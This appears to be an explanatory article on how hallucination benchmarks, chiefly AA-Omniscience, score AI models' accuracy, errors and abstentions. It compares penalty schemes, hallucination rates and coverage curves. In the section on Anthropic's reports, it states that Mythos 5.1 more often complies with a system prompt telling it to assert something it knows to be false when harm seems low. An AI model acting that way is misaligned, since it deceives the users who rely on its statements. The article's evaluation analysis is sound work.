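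Models answer without tools or a search engine. They are told to give just the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. They aren't told how heavily wrong answers are penalized, so this is only partly an open rubric. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unattempted. In the formulas below, c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with each grade, in that order.

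In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The reply is that the model is not aware of who it was, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet." Ginet is the right answer, yet the grade is "not attempted". A guess therefore counts as an abstention if the reply explicitly admits ignorance, whether or not the guess is right. Lu and colleagues' rule would have counted the same reply as a hallucination. The example doesn't settle how to grade "I think it was Goldman", which expresses doubt without such an admission.

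The main score was originally called the Omniscience Index:

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Total scores range from −100 to 100. When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. They point out that no model came close to doing this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point.

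They also publish a hallucination rate:

i / (p + i + a)

Because its denominator leaves out correct answers, this rate can be very different from the share of all questions the model answers wrongly.

At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. It failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22 of every 100 questions asked. A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate would also answer about 22 in 100 wrongly, because 70% of the remaining 32% is 22.4%. The second model's hallucination rate is nearly three times the first's, although users who asked these questions would get a false answer about as often from either.

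The rate is a reasonable measure of what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. In that situation, Haiku usually abstained, while the second model usually gave a wrong answer. If both were asked about a field in which they knew almost nothing, the second would probably produce far more falsehoods. But a model's rate gets worse when it learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain. Suppose the second model, with 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, learned the correct answers to the other 10. Its accuracy would rise to 78% and its wrong answers would stay the same, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer.

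### Three leaders in version 1.1

Artificial Analysis released a new version of the benchmark in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy to separate the models from one another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version, half the original number. Most models score lower on it, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the change of questions rather than a decline in the models.

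Removing easy questions from a test can lower a model's accuracy and index without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answered 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and abstained on 1,200. If the tester removed 3,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, its accuracy would fall from 60% to 20% and its index from 40 to −20. Its hallucination rate would stay at 50%, because correct answers aren't in the denominator. This case is extreme, but it shows an advantage of leaving out correct answers, which is that adding easy questions to a test can't make a model's hallucination rate look better.

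In the new version, where the index is called the net score, a different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published figures let us estimate roughly how the leaders' replies divide. Fable answered 22% of questions wrongly, which is its accuracy minus its net score (68 − 46). Carbon's accuracy, A, satisfies A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54, so A is about 59%. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its score can't be above 46, which puts an upper limit on its accuracy.

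| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2–4% | at least 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable is almost exactly like the second model in the example above. It ranks first in accuracy partly because it attempts nearly every question, which is also why its hallucination rate is so high. Argon declines or only partly answers at least half the questions, so it makes very few errors but can't reach a high accuracy. The rankings would differ even if the models knew the same facts, because guessing never lowers accuracy, but giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining never lowers the hallucination rate.

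Carbon leads on net score only because of the chosen penalty. If a wrong answer loses L points, Fable scores about 68 − 22L and Carbon about 59 − 5L, so Fable leads when L is below roughly 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggested a lighter penalty of 0.5 for a future version, which would leave the two models practically tied. Argon could overtake Carbon only at a penalty of about 4 or more, which suits someone who wants an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

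Even with the harder questions, the best net score is now 54, compared with 4.8 at the original launch. Developers don't seem to have achieved this by training on the questions that Jackson and colleagues made public. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with the public scores 0.2 points lower on average. Small gaps between models mean little. With 3,000 questions, the sampling error on Fable's score is about 1.5 points, so its 2-point gap behind Opus 5.5 could be due to the choice of questions.

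### What Anthropic reports

Developers also test their models' caution and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a trade-off similar to the one between Fable and Carbon. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower.

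If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as in AA-Omniscience, wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the newer model gave 5 more correct answers and 6 more incorrect ones. Its accuracy would be 5 points higher and its net score 1 point lower. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the net score would be 13 points lower. "Slightly below" could therefore describe a trivial change for a user who wants ideas and a substantial one for a user who needs reliable facts.

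Anthropic tests other kinds of honesty separately, and the contents page of one of its system cards lists sections for factual questions, factual honesty in several languages and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic distinguished factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which are presumably false claims about material in the prompt. It also reports that Mythos Preview did better than every earlier Claude model on nearly all the honesty measures.

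These tests are better kept apart because a single score could hide the fact that a model readily admits ignorance but rarely points out a false premise. Factual tests can also miss some falsehoods. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 more often complies when a system prompt tells it to assert something it knows to be false, if the harm seems low. A factual question asked without that prompt would show only that the model knows the right answer.

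### Right answers lost for each error avoided

The drawback of caution is easiest to see when the same model takes the same test with more and less caution. The ratio of correct answers lost to errors avoided measures this drawback. The figures in the table come from experiments by Kalai and colleagues and by He and colleagues. The last row is approximate because it uses averages over eight benchmarks.

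| Change | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Errors avoided per 100 questions | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini abstains freely instead of guessing | 5.8 | 55.9 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 abstains when its two answers disagree | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model raises its threshold from 10% to 90% | 14 | 16 | 0.88 |

A model loses few correct answers for each error it avoids when it withholds mainly answers that would have been wrong. If it abstained at random, it would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion as it normally gives them. Without the check, GPT-5 gave about 49 correct answers and 44 wrong ones, so with random abstention it would have lost about 1.1 correct answers for each error avoided, nearly five times as many as it lost with the check.

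The number of correct answers lost per error avoided, shown in the last column, can also be compared directly with the error penalty, L. Extra caution is worthwhile if L is greater than that number. GPT-5-mini's caution improved its score at almost any penalty. For the model in the last row, raising the threshold helps only if the penalty for an error is nearly as large as the credit for a correct answer. That doesn't show that its caution was poor, since the benchmarks were different and the model already abstained on about 19% of questions at the lower threshold. Further abstentions tend to lose more correct answers for each error avoided, because a model that has already withheld its most doubtful answers must start withholding ones that are more likely to be correct.

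### Ways of combining the measures

A net score reduces correct answers, errors and abstentions to one number, which makes models easy to rank. But very different models can have the same score. Fable scores 46 with 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, and a model with 46 correct answers and no wrong ones would score the same. Fable would suit someone who checks every answer, but the other model would be better for someone who can't check any.

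The score also hides differences between subjects. In the original version, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall index, but GPT-5.1 did best in business, and Grok 4 did best in health and in science and mathematics. Even within a subject, a penalty that suits factual questions may not suit other work. In their announcement of the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up facts, but that in programming, for instance, an attempt that might fail can be useful.

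Artificial Analysis also combines the measures in another way. Its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on nine evaluations, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and gives 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model can therefore earn up to 15 points from this benchmark. This treats the two measures as separate merits, with some strange results:

- A model that always abstained would earn 5 points, all of them for its hallucination rate of zero. With its original results of 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, GPT-5 would earn slightly less, about 4.9.
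- Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4 points. If it learned the answers to the 10 questions in every 100 that it now declines or only partly answers, it would earn 7.8, although it would have gained 10 correct answers and made no new errors.

The second result occurs because the denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks. The net score doesn't have this fault and would rise from 46 to 56.

A stricter method gives no credit for any work that contains a serious falsehood. Artificial Analysis uses this method in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, in which an AI agent reads case documents and writes memos and similar material. Three judges check the work against a list of criteria, but the task scores zero if the work contains even one material hallucination. A lawyer might react similarly to an invented clause in a contract summary. But an abandoned task also scores zero, so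 an agent can't improve its score by stopping when it is uncertain of its facts. The score is also the same for one hallucination as for ten, although Artificial Analysis publishes the average number per task separately.

A tester can also publish the abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which shows whether a model is cautious in general or selective. However, the two rates often don't settle which model is better overall. H abstains less than G on both kinds of question, so the choice between them depends on how much the reader cares about each kind and how often each will come up. The rates also leave out whether the answers were correct. For answerable questions, a tester needs at least the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and not attempted. OpenAI published these shares when it compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, so readers could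 work out the accuracy, any of the usual hallucination rates, and the net score at whatever penalty they preferred.

The fullest method is to plot how the share of wrong answers changes as a model answers more of the questions. The share of questions answered is called *coverage*. To draw the curve, a tester sorts a model's answers by confidence, starts with the most confident, and calculates the error rate each time another answer joins the group. Suppose two models, J and K, have these results:

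| Coverage | Share of J's answers that are wrong | Share of K's answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 23% | 26% |
| 100% | 40% | 30% |

K is more accurate when it has to answer every question. J is better at identifying its doubtful answers, so it is the safer choice for anyone who can leave at least 30% of the questions to someone else. Averaging the three rows would hide this difference, because the results are 24% for J and 25% for K.

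The curve shows the error and coverage a user could get by choosing a cut-off, but not when the model would abstain on its own. J might be capable of 10% error at 40% coverage and still answer every question in an ordinary conversation, getting 40% of them wrong. A tester can plot the model's usual behavior as a separate point. A tester can also trace the curve by telling the model to apply different penalties, as Kalai and colleagues did, but this works only if the model follows the instructions.

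Full coverage isn't a sensible goal when some of the questions have no answer. If 30 of 100 questions are about invented things, even a model that knows everything should answer only the other 70, for 70% coverage. Forcing it to answer all 100 would raise its error rate to 30%. A test that mixes the two kinds of question should therefore plot error rate against coverage for the answerable ones only, and report abstention on questions about invented things separately.
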